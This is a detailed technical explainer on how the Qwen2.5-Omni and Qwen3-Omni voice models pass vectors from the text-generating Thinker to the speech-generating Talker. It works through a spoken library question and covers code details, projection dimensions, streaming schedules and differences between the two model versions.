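# The handoff from Thinker to Talker in Qwen-Omni voice models

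## How a Thinker-Talker model turns a question into speech

Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni are voice models from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba. They take in text, audio, images and video, and answer in text and speech at the same time. Their weights are open, so anyone can download the trained parameters, run the models and look at the numbers they compute along the way.

A Thinker-Talker model relies mainly on two language models. The larger one, the Thinker, takes in the user's input and writes the reply as text. It passes vectors and tokens to the smaller one, the Talker, which turns them into codes for speech. These vectors and tokens are called the handoff.

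### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. Most common words are a single token, and rarer words are split into several. Qwen3-Omni's vocabulary has 151,643 regular tokens, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025). For each token, the model looks up a vector, or long list of numbers, called the token embedding. The look-up ignores context, so "six" has the same embedding in "closes at six" and "six eggs".

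The Thinker adds context through its layers, each of which is a round of computation that updates the vector at every position in the sequence using information from earlier positions. A hidden state is the vector a layer produces at one position. After a few layers, the hidden state for "six" in "closes at six" differs a good deal from the one in "six eggs" because it includes information from the earlier words. Hugging Face's documentation page *Qwen2.5-Omni* lists 28 layers and vectors of 3,584 numbers for the 7B model's Thinker. Qwen3-Omni's Thinker has 48 layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers.

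The model uses the last hidden state in the sequence to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again to get the next one. Both the Thinker and the Talker use this method, called autoregressive generation.

The Talker generates codec tokens, which represent sound. A codec is a program that compresses audio into codes and rebuilds audio from them. The kind used here cuts a recording into short slices and matches each slice to the nearest entry in a learned table, called the codebook. The number of that entry is the codec token. Because codec tokens come from a finite list, as text tokens do, a language model can generate a sequence of them, and a decoder then turns the sequence into a waveform.

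### One question, from microphone to loudspeaker

Suppose a user asks Qwen3-Omni aloud whether the library closes at six. The recording lasts four seconds, and the model replies, "Yes, the library closes at six."

**Audio encoder.** The software first resamples the recording to 16,000 samples a second, which gives 64,000 numbers. It converts these into a spectrogram, a chart of the energy in 128 frequency bands, with a new column every 10 milliseconds, or 400 columns in total. The audio encoder, a network of about 650 million parameters, then shortens the sequence by a factor of eight, to about 50 vectors, one for every 80 milliseconds of the question. Each vector has 2,048 numbers, the same size as a token embedding, so it can occupy a position in the Thinker's input alongside the text. Positions filled by audio, images or video are called media positions. (A separate vision encoder produces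 the vectors for images and video.) The 50 vectors contain the words only implicitly, together with the speaker's voice and any noise in the room, because no step so far has transcribed the question.

**Thinker.** The Thinker runs the system prompt, any earlier turns of the conversation and the 50 media positions through its layers, then generates the reply. "Yes, the library closes at six." is eight tokens if each word and punctuation mark takes one. If the user wants only text, the process can stop here.

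For each token of the reply, Qwen2.5-Omni passes the Thinker's hidden states to the Talker. Qwen3-Omni passes only token embeddings for text, but still passes hidden states for media positions. The Talker's vectors are smaller than the Thinker's (1,024 numbers against 2,048 in Qwen3-Omni), so a learned projection converts the Thinker's vectors to the Talker's size. According to the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report*, the Thinker processes its input in chunks, and the Talker starts on each finished chunk while the Thinker processes the next.

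**Talker.** The Talker generates speech one frame at a time. A frame is one time step of codec tokens and covers 80 milliseconds in Qwen3-Omni, so if the spoken answer lasts two seconds, it takes 25 frames. Each frame has 16 codec tokens, each from a different codebook. The first token roughly describes the sound, and each later one corrects part of the remaining error. The main body of the Talker predicts only the first token of each frame. A small add-on network of 80 million parameters, the multi-token prediction module, predicts the other 15. The spoken answer therefore takes 400 codec tokens, while its text takes eight tokens.

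The **waveform decoder**, Code2Wav, is a convolutional network of about 200 million parameters that turns each frame into sound. It uses only the current frame and earlier ones, so it can decode a frame as soon as the Talker finishes it. According to OpenVINO, a toolkit for running models, each frame yields 1,920 samples at 24,000 samples a second. The 25 frames in the example make 48,000 samples.

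Qwen2.5-Omni follows the same steps with different components. Its audio encoder produces 25 vectors a second, so the four-second question fills 100 media positions. Its Talker uses a single codebook and generates one codec token per step. The decoder produces two spectrogram columns for each codec token and 240 audio samples for each column. At 24,000 samples a second, this works out to 50 codec tokens a second, or 100 for a two-second answer. The decoder has two stages. First, a diffusion transformer, a network that starts from noise and refines it in several passes, generates a spectrogram from the codec tokens. Then a second network, BigVGAN, converts the spectrogram to a waveform. The diffusion stage works on blocks of tokens, so it has to wait until the Talker has produced enough of them. The Qwen team gives this wait as a reason for replacing the diffusion stage in Qwen3-Omni.

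The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* gives a theoretical delay of 234 milliseconds between the end of the question and the first packet of sound, with one user on the system. This is the sum of the separate stages: 72 milliseconds to prepare the input, 88 for the Thinker's first token, 57 for the Talker's first token, 14 for the multi-token module and 3 for the waveform decoder. With six simultaneous users, the total rises to 1,172 milliseconds. After the first packet, the model generates speech faster than it plays, taking about 0.47 of the playback time for a single user. In a long reply, the user therefore hears the opening words while the Thinker is still writing later ones, so any check on the reply has to keep up with the speech or delay it.

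### Why the team split the model in two

The Qwen team wanted the model to produce text and speech together "while avoiding interference between the two modalities", according to the Qwen2.5-Omni abstract reproduced on Hugging Face. In the example, Qwen2.5-Omni's answer is eight text tokens and about 100 codec tokens. A single model that produced both in one stream would spend more than nine-tenths of its steps on sound and use the same layers for both, with the words of the answer scattered among codes for pitch and breath. With the split, the Thinker generates only text. Codec tokens never enter its sequence, and the Talker sends nothing back to it during a reply.

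A simpler way to get the same separation is to pass a language model's output to an ordinary text-to-speech program, as many voice assistants have done. The speech program receives only the text and has to infer the delivery from it. For example, "Yes, the library closes at six" could reassure someone with an hour to spare or warn someone who is about to miss closing time.

In Qwen3-Omni, the Talker has access to the conversation so far, including vectors that the Thinker computed from the user's audio. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* argues that good speech requires adapting prosody (rhythm, stress and melody), loudness and emotion to the course of the conversation, and it mentions speech translation as a task that should preserve the original speaker's prosody and timbre. The team also describes the Thinker and Talker as one system that allows end-to-end training, whereas developers usually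 train a language model and a separate speech program independently.

The Thinker-Talker design differs from the older chain in degree. On the text side, Qwen3-Omni's handoff carries little beyond the words themselves, so its Talker is closer to a conventional speech program than its predecessor's was. Moving away from the chain also makes the handoff much harder to inspect, because an engineer can read everything in a text string but can't easily interpret vectors of 2,048 or 3,584 numbers.

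### The released models

| | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinker | 28 layers, vectors of 3,584; about 7.6 billion parameters | whole model: about 6 billion parameters | 48 layers, vectors of 2,048; 30 billion parameters, 3 billion active |
| Talker | 24 layers, vectors of 896; about 1.35 billion parameters | within the total above | 20 layers, vectors of 1,024; 3 billion parameters, 0.3 billion active |
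| Audio input | 25 vectors a second | 25 vectors a second | 12.5 vectors a second |
| Codec | 1 codebook, 50 tokens a second | 1 codebook, 50 tokens a second | 16 codebooks, 12.5 frames (200 tokens) a second |
| Waveform decoder | diffusion transformer, then BigVGAN | diffusion transformer, then BigVGAN | causal convolutional network |
| Release | 26 March 2025 | 2025 | September 2025 |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | separate licence file | Apache 2.0 |

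The parameter counts for the 7B model are calculated from the dimensions of its layers. The total for the 3B model is estimated from its download size, since Qwen distributes about 12 gigabytes of weights and most parameters take two bytes each. The "3B" in the name presumably counts only the Thinker's language model.

"30B-A3B" means 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active for each token. The Thinker and Talker in Qwen3-Omni are both mixture-of-experts models. Each layer has 128 small sub-networks called experts, and a router selects eight of them per token in the Thinker and six in the Talker. The Talker does roughly a tenth of the Thinker's computation per token, though it has to produce many steps of output for a long reply.

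A DeepLearning.AI news item, *Better Multimodal Performance With Open Weights*, lists the 7B model under Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use and modification. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* lists the same licence for the three Qwen3-Omni checkpoints. The 3B model has its own licence file, which anyone planning to build on the model should read first.

Only the Instruct checkpoint of those three Qwen3-Omni checkpoints can speak. Qwen lists it as containing both the Thinker and the Talker. The Thinking checkpoint, which writes out its reasoning before its answer, contains only the Thinker, as does the Captioner, which describes audio recordings in text. Experiments on either of these can examine the Thinker's hidden states but not what a Talker does with them. Both sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni include a Talker.

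Users can switch off the Talker in models that have one, and the model then returns only text. This saves about 10 gigabytes of GPU memory in Qwen3-Omni and about 2 in Qwen2.5-Omni. With the Talker on, Qwen2.5-Omni offers two voices, Chelsie and Ethan, and Qwen3-Omni adds a third, Aiden. Qwen warns that Qwen2.5-Omni's audio output may not work as expected unless users keep a fixed system prompt, which introduces the model as "a virtual human". In an ordinary chain, the speech program would never see the system prompt, so the warning suggests that more than the reply's words can affect the speech.

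A transcript of the Thinker's reply contains the eight tokens of "Yes, the library closes at six." Whether the transcript also determines the speech depends on the answers to three questions. First, what does the Thinker pass to the Talker, and how much of it goes beyond the words? Second, can a developer monitor the handoff, for instance with a probe (a small classifier that learns to read a property from hidden states), or change the speech there by steering (adding a chosen vector to those states)? Third, what tone, timing or even words does the Talker add on its own that the transcript doesn't show?

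## What Qwen2.5-Omni passes to its Talker

In the abstract that Hugging Face reproduces in its documentation, the Qwen team describes the Talker as a model that "directly utilizes the hidden representations from the Thinker". The released code shows which of the Thinker's 28 layers supplies these representations, what else the Talker receives, and when it receives each piece, all of which the abstract leaves out. The change *Add Qwen2.5-Omni (#36752)* brought the model into transformers, Hugging Face's open-source library for running models, on 14 April 2025. The code's copyright notice names both the Qwen team and Hugging Face. Its `generate()` function runs the Thinker, assembles the Talker's inputs and then runs the Talker.

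In `generate()`, the Thinker finishes the whole reply before the Talker produces its first codec token. A streaming server would run the two models concurrently, but it would have to supply the Talker with the same vectors in the same order.

### The vector for a reply token

While the Thinker runs, the library can keep a record of the vectors at every position: the one that enters the first layer, then the output of each layer in turn. For a text token, the vector that enters the first layer is the token embedding. `generate()` takes the first and last entries in this record and adds them. For the reply token $y_t$, the Talker therefore gets

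$$v_t = e(y_t) + h_t$$

where $e(y_t)$ is the token embedding and $h_t$ is the Thinker's last-layer hidden state at the same position. In the 7B model both have 3,584 numbers. The code adds them number by number, so the result also has 3,584 numbers, and nothing in it marks which part came from where. The outputs of the other 27 layers stay in the Thinker.

"At the same position" means that the Thinker computes $h_t$ with $y_t$ as its input. If the reply is "Yes, the library closes at six," the Thinker picks "Yes" using the hidden state at the last position of the prompt. It then runs on "Yes" to produce $h_1$, which it uses to pick the comma. So $h_t$ already takes $y_t$ into account, and the Thinker uses it to predict $y_{t+1}$. Pairing each word with the state used to pick it would be off by one position.

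This affects both the start and the end of the reply. At the start, $v_1$ doesn't exist until the Thinker has run on "Yes", whereas the embedding of "Yes" is available as soon as the software picks the word. Sending hidden states therefore requires one extra Thinker step before speech can begin. At the end, the Thinker never runs on the last token it generates, so the example has nine generated tokens but only eight reply vectors. The last token is normally an invisible end-of-turn marker, so the Talker misses no text. But if the reply hits the length limit (1,024 tokens by default), the last token is ordinary text that appears in the transcript but never reaches the Talker.

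### The prompt and the user's audio

The Talker also gets a vector for every position before the reply, including the system prompt, any earlier turns and the user's question. When the reply is short, these make up most of the vectors it receives. In the library example, the four-second question fills 100 media positions and the standard system prompt takes about 32 tokens. With the markers between turns, that makes roughly 150 vectors, compared with eight for the answer.

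At text positions in the prompt, the vector is again the embedding plus the last-layer state. Media positions have no word to look up, so the software puts a placeholder token there and overwrites its embedding with the output of the audio or vision encoder.

The first version of the code made no exception for these positions. It added the first and last entries as usual, so the Talker got the encoder's output plus the hidden state. Later versions of transformers set the first part to zero at every audio, image and video position before adding. That leaves

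$$v_i = h_i$$

at a media position $i$, and only the hidden state crosses. The Qwen team presumably trained the Talker with zeros there and the later code restores the match, though the code alone can't prove it.

The difference affects what information about the user's voice can reach the Talker. In the first version, the Talker received a direct copy of the audio encoder's output, including any information it contained about pitch, accent or background noise. In the version that uses zeros, any such information has to be preserved through all 28 layers of the Thinker, which is trained to predict text. Experiments on the two versions could give different results even with identical weights, so anyone reporting one should state the library version.

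Between the prompt and the reply, `generate()` inserts one more vector, which selects the voice. Each voice has its own start token, and the code looks up that token's embedding in the Thinker's table. The Thinker never runs on this token, so the vector contains no hidden state. Each voice also has a stored conditioning vector and a reference spectrogram, but those go straight to the waveform decoder.

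The Talker also receives the numerical IDs of the prompt tokens. It uses them only to work out position numbers, for instance to place the pieces of a video in time, so they don't give it a second way to get the prompt's words.

### Why speech depends on the system prompt

The handoff helps explain the warning in Hugging Face's documentation that speech may fail without the standard one-sentence system prompt. The prompt's own vectors are among the first in the Talker's input, and the prompt also influences every later hidden state, because the Thinker computes each one from everything before it. If a developer replaces the standard sentence with "You work at the front desk of a public library" and the model gives the same answer about closing time, the embedding of "six" stays the same, but its hidden state changes, and so does the vector that the Talker gets.

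The most likely explanation for the warning is that the team trained the Talker mostly or entirely on conversations that began with the standard sentence. Other prompts would then give it combinations of vectors that were rare or absent in its training data. The documentation doesn't describe the failure, which could be anything from an odd tone to missing words.

This is inconvenient because developers usually put their own instructions in the system prompt. They can keep the standard sentence there and move their instructions to the first user message. This preserves the opening vectors, although the instructions still affect the hidden states that follow.

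### One vector per codec step

The abstract also calls the Talker a "dual-track" model. One track holds the text-side vectors described above, and the other holds the sound generated so far. At each step the code adds together one item from each track.

Let $a_k$ be the codec token that the Talker generates at step $k$, and let $c(a_k)$ be its embedding. The Talker has its own embedding table for codec tokens, with 8,448 entries. Each entry has 3,584 numbers, the same as the Thinker's vectors, so that the two can be added. The input to the Talker's first layer at step $k$ is

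$$x_k = W\,(c(a_{k-1}) + r_k) + b$$

where $r_k$ is the next item on the text side. $W$ and $b$ are the learned weights of a single linear projection, which the code calls `thinker_to_talker_proj`. It turns 3,584 numbers into 896, the size of the Talker's own vectors. At the first step there is no previous codec token, so a start marker takes its place.

While the reply lasts, $r_k$ is simply $v_k$. Each step uses up one reply vector. After the last one comes the embedding of an end-of-text token, then the embedding of a padding token, which the code reuses at every remaining step. For a two-second answer the schedule looks like this:

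| Talker step | From the text side | Previous codec token | Sound generated after this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Yes" | start marker | 20 ms |
| 2 | "," | 1st | 40 ms |
| 3 | "the" | 2nd | 60 ms |
| 4 | "library" | 3rd | 80 ms |
| 5 | "closes" | 4th | 100 ms |
| 6 | "at" | 5th | 120 ms |
| 7 | "six" | 6th | 140 ms |
| 8 | "." | 7th | 160 ms |
| 9 | end of text | 8th | 180 ms |
| 10 to 100 | padding | 9th to 99th | 2 seconds |
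| 101 | padding | 100th | no more sound: the Talker generates an end token |

The Talker has the full sentence before it has generated a fifth of a second of sound, probably before it has finished saying "Yes". The vector for "six" goes in at step 7. If the word comes about a second and a half into the answer, the Talker starts to pronounce it around step 75. By then its only new input from the text side is padding, so it has to get the word from the step 7 input, which its layers can still use.

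The handoff does not align codec tokens with words. The Talker has to track its own position in the sentence, and a tracking error can make it skip or repeat a word even when the handoff is correct.

The Talker produces 50 codec tokens per second of speech and takes in one text token with each. In the example, it speaks four text tokens a second, so it takes in text 12.5 times as fast as it speaks it. The longer the reply, the further ahead of the speech the text input can get. At the same pace, a 300-token reply lasts 75 seconds, but the Talker has taken in all of the text after six seconds.

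The schedule also requires the Thinker to be fast enough in a streaming system. Until the text runs out, every 20 milliseconds of speech needs another reply vector, so a Thinker that writes 25 tokens a second can supply the Talker at only half the speed of playback. Nobody would notice this in an eight-token answer, but a 300-token reply would take 12 seconds to write, and the Talker could generate only six seconds of speech in that time. The server would have to buffer audio before starting playback or leave gaps in the speech.

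The default limits in `generate()` cause another mismatch. The Thinker may write up to 1,024 tokens, but the Talker stops after 4,096 codec tokens, or about 82 seconds of sound. At four text tokens a second, that covers roughly the first 330 tokens of a reply, so the transcript of a longer reply would include text that the model never speaks. Developers can raise the Talker's limit.

### The odds of the next word

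The Thinker's output head, the component that turns hidden states into probabilities, works directly on $h_t$. It has a table with one row for each of 152,064 vocabulary entries. To score a candidate word $w$, the head multiplies its row $u_w$ with $h_t$ number by number and adds up the results. The scores then become probabilities:

$$p(y_{t+1} = w) = \frac{\exp(u_w \cdot h_t)}{\sum_{w'} \exp(u_{w'} \cdot h_t)}$$

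The table is fixed, so $h_t$ determines the probability of every possible next token. The transcript shows only the one that the software picked.

In "closes at six", the Thinker's vector for "at", $h_6$, contains the probabilities for the next word. In one conversation, the Thinker might give "six" a probability of 98%. In another, with conflicting information about opening hours, it might give "six" 40% and "five" 35%, and the software might still pick "six". The two transcripts would be identical, but the vectors for "at" would differ. The next vector contains the embedding of "six", so the handoff includes both the probabilities and the chosen word.

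An outside observer can recover the Thinker's token probabilities exactly, apart from rounding. The transcript identifies $y_t$ and the embedding table is public, so the observer can subtract $e(y_t)$ from $v_t$ to get $h_t$. Applying the output head to $h_t$ gives the full list of probabilities.

The probabilities almost certainly determine the hidden state, too. Two different hidden states can give the same probabilities only if their difference produces the same score with all 152,064 rows of the table. A nonzero vector of 3,584 numbers can't satisfy that many conditions unless the table has a very unusual structure. So, in principle, the last-layer state and the list of probabilities contain the same information. If $h_t$ contains something about tone, then tone must also shift the odds of some next tokens, perhaps only very unlikely ones.

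This is an upper limit on what a developer could extract from the handoff. It doesn't show that the Talker uses the odds, for example by sounding less sure when "six" was only slightly more likely than another word.

### Why the team sends both parts

A streaming system has to start speaking before the text is complete, but the right delivery of the first words can depend on what comes later. The Qwen team therefore includes the Thinker's hidden states in the sum. The team argues that these states implicitly convey the tone and attitude of the coming content, so the Talker can begin in a suitable manner.

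The schedule suggests that the hidden states help most with the opening syllables. At its first step, the Talker has the prompt and "Yes" but none of the words after it, so the hidden states are the only part of the handoff that could indicate whether this "Yes" will reassure the user or warn them. Half a second into the speech, the Talker can have 25 tokens of text, which is often a full sentence or more. From then on it can base much of the delivery on the words themselves, though hidden states may still help with a change of mood several sentences ahead.

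The last layer is a slightly awkward choice for this purpose, because its output feeds directly into the prediction of the next token, while earlier layers may hold more information about how the sentence will continue. End-to-end training, which the team says the design allows, could still have led the last layer to carry useful information about delivery.

The Talker receives token embeddings because it needs them to know which words to pronounce. According to the Qwen team, the Thinker's hidden states mainly reflect meaning, so words that sound nothing alike can have very similar states.

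This problem can arise because the last layer's hidden state is used to predict the next word. Suppose the Thinker had written "the library shuts at six" instead of "closes". After either verb, the most likely next word is "at", followed by a time. Predicting that doesn't require much information about which verb came before, so the two hidden states could be close together. The embeddings of "closes" and "shuts" are separate rows in a table, so adding the right row to the hidden state gives the Talker a way to tell the verbs apart.

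How easily the Talker can identify the word from the sum depends on the relative magnitudes of the hidden state and the embedding. If hidden states were a hundred times larger in magnitude than embeddings, the word would be hard to detect. The code adds the two without weighting them, so their relative magnitudes depend entirely on the trained weights, and anyone with the model could measure them.

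Hidden states can occasionally help with pronunciation too. "Close" ends in a different sound in "they close at six" and "the library is close", but its embedding is the same in both. Its hidden state also carries information from the preceding words, which may distinguish the two pronunciations. The Talker could also infer the pronunciation from the surrounding embeddings, as any text-to-speech system must.

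Both reasons are plausible arguments for the design, but testing them would require training otherwise identical Talkers with one of the two inputs removed and comparing the speech. The Qwen team evidently came to consider the first reason less important, since Qwen3-Omni no longer passes hidden states for text.

### What the projection removes

Every vector in the handoff has to go through the projection, which reduces it to a quarter of its size. This puts a hard limit on how much of the handoff can affect the speech.

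$W$ has 896 rows and 3,584 columns. By a basic result of linear algebra, at least

$$3{,}584 - 896 = 2{,}688$$

independent directions in the input have no effect on the output. If $n$ is a vector made up of these directions, then $Wn = 0$, and so

$$W(v_t + n) = W v_t$$

Adding $n$ to the vector for "six", however large $n$ is, would leave the Talker's input unchanged apart from rounding. Three quarters of the dimensions in the handoff likewise have no effect on the Talker's input. A developer can find them from the projection's weights without running the model.

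The projection removes 2,688 dimensions, much as casting a three-dimensional object's shadow onto a wall removes one. If the lamp is far away, moving the object straight towards it doesn't change the shadow. Similarly, changing the projection's input only along the removed dimensions doesn't change its output.

The true loss may be larger, because the projection can shrink some of the remaining 896 directions so much that they hardly matter. The code also adds the previous codec token's embedding before projecting, so the same 896 numbers have to represent that token too. Each input to the Talker therefore combines the last slice of sound, the identity of a word and the Thinker's hidden state.

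This limits the earlier result about the odds of the next word. All 152,064 probabilities can be reconstructed from the full vector, but the Talker gets only a compressed version, and two hidden states that imply different odds can become identical after the projection. Training may well have preserved the directions that matter for speech, such as those that separate "closes" from "shuts", but there was no particular pressure to preserve the rest.

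On average, a quarter of a random direction's squared length, or about half of its length, lies in the part that the projection preserves. Directions that correspond to a meaningful property aren't random, though, and could survive almost entirely or not at all. A probe that finds the Thinker's uncertainty in $v_t$ may therefore be detecting something that can't affect the speech because the projection discards it. Training the probe on $W v_t$ instead rules this out, because the Talker gets only those 896 numbers from the vector.

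## What Qwen3-Omni passes to its Talker

For text, Qwen3-Omni's Talker receives only token embeddings, without the Thinker's hidden states that Qwen2.5-Omni adds to them. It still receives hidden states at media positions.

The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* states in section 2.1 that the Talker has stopped using the Thinker's hidden states for text. The same passage says that the Talker's speech depends on nothing but features from sound, images and video. This second claim can't be literally true, since the Talker would then have no words to pronounce. Section 2.4 gives a fuller list of inputs: the text tokens of the conversation so far, the Thinker's representations of audio and visual input, and the text of the current reply as it streams in.

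Let $x_i$ be the item at position $i$ of the prompt, and $h_i^{(\ell)}$ the hidden state that layer $\ell$ of the Thinker computes there. Before the projection to the Talker's size, the prompt contributes

$$z_i = \begin{cases} e(x_i) & \text{if position } i \text{ holds text} \\ h_i^{(\ell)} & \text{if position } i \text{ holds audio, image or video} \end{cases}$$

and each reply token contributes

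$$v_t = e(y_t)$$

The Talker gets the same vector of 2,048 numbers for "six" in "Yes, the library closes at six" as it would for "six" in a recipe.

The Talker still receives the spoken question as hidden states, one for each media position. The transformers code for the Thinker (Hugging Face, 2025) counts 13 positions for every full second of sound, so a four-second question fills 52, slightly more than the 50 expected from the rounded rate of 12.5 a second. Each second has 100 spectrogram columns, which are halved three times, rounding up, to 50, 25 and then 13.

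The team's description of the architecture doesn't specify which layer $\ell$ is. An early layer would stay close to the audio encoder's output, while the last layer is used to predict the next token and may have lost some information about the sound. For images, the Thinker's code adds extra features from the vision encoder after each of the first several layers, so a state from the first layer would lack some of the visual information.

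### Conflicting descriptions

The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* describes the change inconsistently. In the caption of its overview diagram, the Talker still receives "high-level representations directly from Thinker", with no exception for text. Section 2.5, on streaming, uses almost the same phrase for what the Thinker sends after it processes a chunk of input.

The streaming passage is easier to reconcile with the change because it concerns prefilling, when a model processes its input before generating anything. If the input includes audio, the Thinker does send hidden states at this stage. But the caption covers the whole process, and it fits Qwen2.5-Omni better than Qwen3-Omni.

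The older wording has also spread beyond the Qwen team. In a July 2026 guide to running Qwen3-Omni, the software company Red Hat (2026) writes that the Talker generates codes "from the Thinker's hidden states". This is partly right for the spoken library question. If the user types it, there are no media positions, and by the team's account the Talker gets no hidden states. A developer who relied on the caption or the guide could build a monitor for a signal that never reaches the Talker.

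### What vLLM sends from one model to the other

Serving software offers a way to check what the Talker receives, because its developers need to know which vectors to copy when the Thinker and Talker run on different GPUs. vLLM, an open-source project for serving language models, described its system for Qwen3-Omni in July 2026.

The first transfer contains the embeddings and hidden states from the Thinker's run over the prompt. Each later transfer contains one new row, `embed.decode`, the embedding of the newest reply token. An earlier version of the software resent the prompt's vectors at every step. The developers removed the repeats and report that this and related optimizations did not change the audio output.

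The saving is large for long prompts. At two bytes per number, a vector of 2,048 numbers takes about 4 kilobytes. A prompt of 10,000 positions, or about 13 minutes of audio, has two such vectors at each position, an embedding and a hidden state, which take up about 82 megabytes in total. Sending them all again with each token of a 300-token reply would move nearly 25 gigabytes. In a test with a long prompt, the optimizations together cut the time to complete the response from 21.3 seconds to 7.4 seconds, though vLLM doesn't report how much of this came from the smaller transfers.

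This is strong evidence about the reply, because a server that sent only embeddings couldn't run the Talker properly if the Talker needed the Thinker's hidden states there. The evidence about text in the prompt is weaker. The first transfer appears to include hidden states for all prompt positions, but the Talker may not use every vector copied to its GPU. For prompt text, the main evidence is still the Qwen team's statement. It would be odd, though, for the Talker to use hidden states for "library" in a typed question but only the embedding for the same word in the reply.

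Names in the software can also be misleading. The Talker's buffer `hidden_states.trailing_text` presumably holds reply text that the Talker hasn't processed yet, but the rows that arrive during the reply are embeddings, not hidden states. Another buffer, `embed.tts_pad_projected`, appears to hold a padding vector already converted to the Talker's size. Both names fit Qwen2.5-Omni's schedule of one text item per step, followed by padding.

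If Qwen3-Omni keeps that schedule, its Talker takes in 12.5 text tokens per second of speech, compared with 50 in Qwen2.5-Omni, because each Talker step covers 80 milliseconds of sound instead of 20. "Six", the seventh token of the answer, would go in after 480 milliseconds of sound instead of 120. For a 300-token reply that lasts 75 seconds, the Talker would take in the text over the first 24 seconds of speech instead of the first six.

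With the slower schedule, the Thinker doesn't have to generate tokens as quickly. The Qwen team calculates that the Thinker writes 75 tokens a second when serving a single user, six times as many as the Talker would need for continuous playback. Because the Talker doesn't have to wait for a hidden state, speech can also begin one Thinker step earlier, which saves about 13 milliseconds at that speed.

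The position numbers in Qwen3-Omni's Talker are also simpler. In vLLM, they count up in order, so any information about where an object was in the picture has to come from the hidden states.

### The Thinker's work on the answer

While the Thinker generates the answer "Yes, the library closes at six", it computes hidden states at every layer for each token, but none of them reach the Talker during that answer.

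This follows from the definitions above. The Thinker's code uses a causal mask, which stops each position from using anything that comes after it. For a media position $i$ in the prompt, the hidden state is therefore a function of the input up to that point:

$$h_i^{(\ell)} = f_\ell(x_1, \ldots, x_i)$$

The prompt comes before the reply, so none of the prompt's vectors depend on the reply. Each reply token's vector comes from a fixed table, so it depends only on that token. The Thinker's work on the answer therefore affects the Talker only through the words the Thinker chooses.

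In the earlier example with conflicting opening hours, the Thinker gave "six" a probability of 40%. Qwen2.5-Omni's vector for "at" contains that probability, but Qwen3-Omni's vector would be the same if the Thinker had given "six" 98%. The Talker could make the answer sound less certain only if it found some sign of the conflict earlier in the conversation.

Qwen2.5-Omni's hidden states are also fully determined by the prompt and the words of the reply. Anyone with the weights could run the Thinker over the same conversation and get the same states, apart from rounding. Qwen2.5-Omni's Talker therefore receives the result of a large computation that it would otherwise have to do itself. Qwen3-Omni's Talker, which has about a tenth of the Thinker's parameters, does not receive that result.

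The loss should matter most in the opening syllables, where Qwen2.5-Omni's Talker can use hidden states to anticipate the tone of words still to come, but Qwen3-Omni's Talker has to choose a tone from the conversation so far and the first word or two. The slower schedule prolongs the problem, since half a second into the speech the Talker would have only about six text tokens.

The user's audio might give the Talker an indirect hint about the answer. By the last slice of "Does the library close at six?", the Thinker has processed nearly the whole question, and its hidden state there could already contain something about the likely answer. A few text tokens then end the user's turn and begin the model's. The Thinker picks "Yes" from its hidden state at the last of these tokens, but the Talker doesn't receive that state because the position holds text.

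Information can also reach the Talker indirectly in later turns. If the user replies aloud, "Are you sure?", the new audio positions come after the first answer, so the Thinker can use its earlier states, including those for "at six", when it computes the states for the reply. Some of what it computed for the first answer could then reach the Talker through those states during the second answer.

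### Why the order of the prompt matters

The causal mask also prevents the hidden states at media positions from depending on anything that comes later in the input. Suppose a user uploads a recording in Spanish and then types "Translate this into English". The Thinker would compute the same hidden states for the recording if the user had typed "Count the speakers" instead. If the instruction comes before the recording, it can affect all of those hidden states.

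An experiment on the handoff should therefore keep the order fixed. Otherwise, a difference between two sets of hidden states could come from the instruction's position.

Audio and images are a small exception, because their encoders run before the Thinker applies its mask. The audio encoder processes sound in windows. The Qwen team trained it with windows of one to eight seconds, so the vector for an early slice may contain information about sound later in the same window. The vision encoder can likewise combine information from across a picture.

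### Conversation history and the system prompt

The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* says the Talker "shares access to the full conversational history", but it is unclear what "full" covers. The report also says the Thinker and Talker can have separate system prompts, which would make little sense if the Talker always received the Thinker's prompt as well. The fuller list in section 2.4 includes past text tokens but doesn't mention the Talker's own past codec tokens. If the list is complete, the Talker receives the words of its earlier answers but has no direct record of how they sounded.

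Software can also pass on less of the conversation than the team describes. A developer whose results depend on the system prompt or earlier answers should check which positions the installed version forwards to the Talker.

Even if the software didn't pass the Thinker's system prompt to the Talker, the prompt could still affect the speech. Suppose the prompt is "You work at the front desk of a public library". The spoken question comes after the prompt, so the question's 52 hidden states can depend on the prompt. If the question is typed instead, the prompt can affect the speech only through the words of the reply.

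### The two handoffs side by side

The table uses the library example and the later version of the Qwen2.5-Omni code, which passes only hidden states at media positions.

| | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Four-second spoken question | 100 last-layer hidden states | 52 hidden states |
| The same question, typed | embedding plus hidden state for each token | embeddings only |
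| "at" in the answer | embedding plus hidden state, which contains the odds of the next word | embedding of "at" |
| "six" in two different conversations | different vectors | the same vector |
| When a reply token's vector is available | after the Thinker runs on the token | as soon as the Thinker picks the token |
| Size before and after projection | 3,584 to 896 | 2,048 to 1,024 |
| Sound per Talker step | 20 ms | 80 ms |
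| How the Thinker's work on the answer can affect its speech | through the words and the hidden states | through the words only |

With typed input, Qwen3-Omni's Talker does much the same job as a text-to-speech program that also has the text of the conversation. It differs from such a program when the input is spoken, because it then receives vectors that no transcript contains.

### Why the team made the change

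The Qwen team's first reason is that, for text, "discrete tokens and embeddings are effectively information-equivalent". Each row of the embedding table identifies its token as long as no two rows are identical. The projection halves the size of the vector, but it can still keep the tokens distinct, because there are only about 152,000 of them and 1,024 numbers are more than enough to tell them apart. An engineer could compute the projected version of every token once and then read the text side of the handoff by matching each vector against that list.

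This explains why the Talker can work with embeddings instead of words, but not why it can do without the hidden states the team removed. Hidden states may add no new information, since the Thinker computes them from the same conversation, but that was equally true of Qwen2.5-Omni, where the team considered them useful. The team's description of the new architecture doesn't compare Talkers trained with and without hidden states, so it's uncertain how much removing them hurts performance in practice.

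The team kept hidden states at media positions because some speech has to match the audio or video, as in speech translation. If someone says angrily in Spanish that the library has already closed, the English text gives the Talker the complaint but not how the speaker sounded. The recording's hidden states could supply some of that information.

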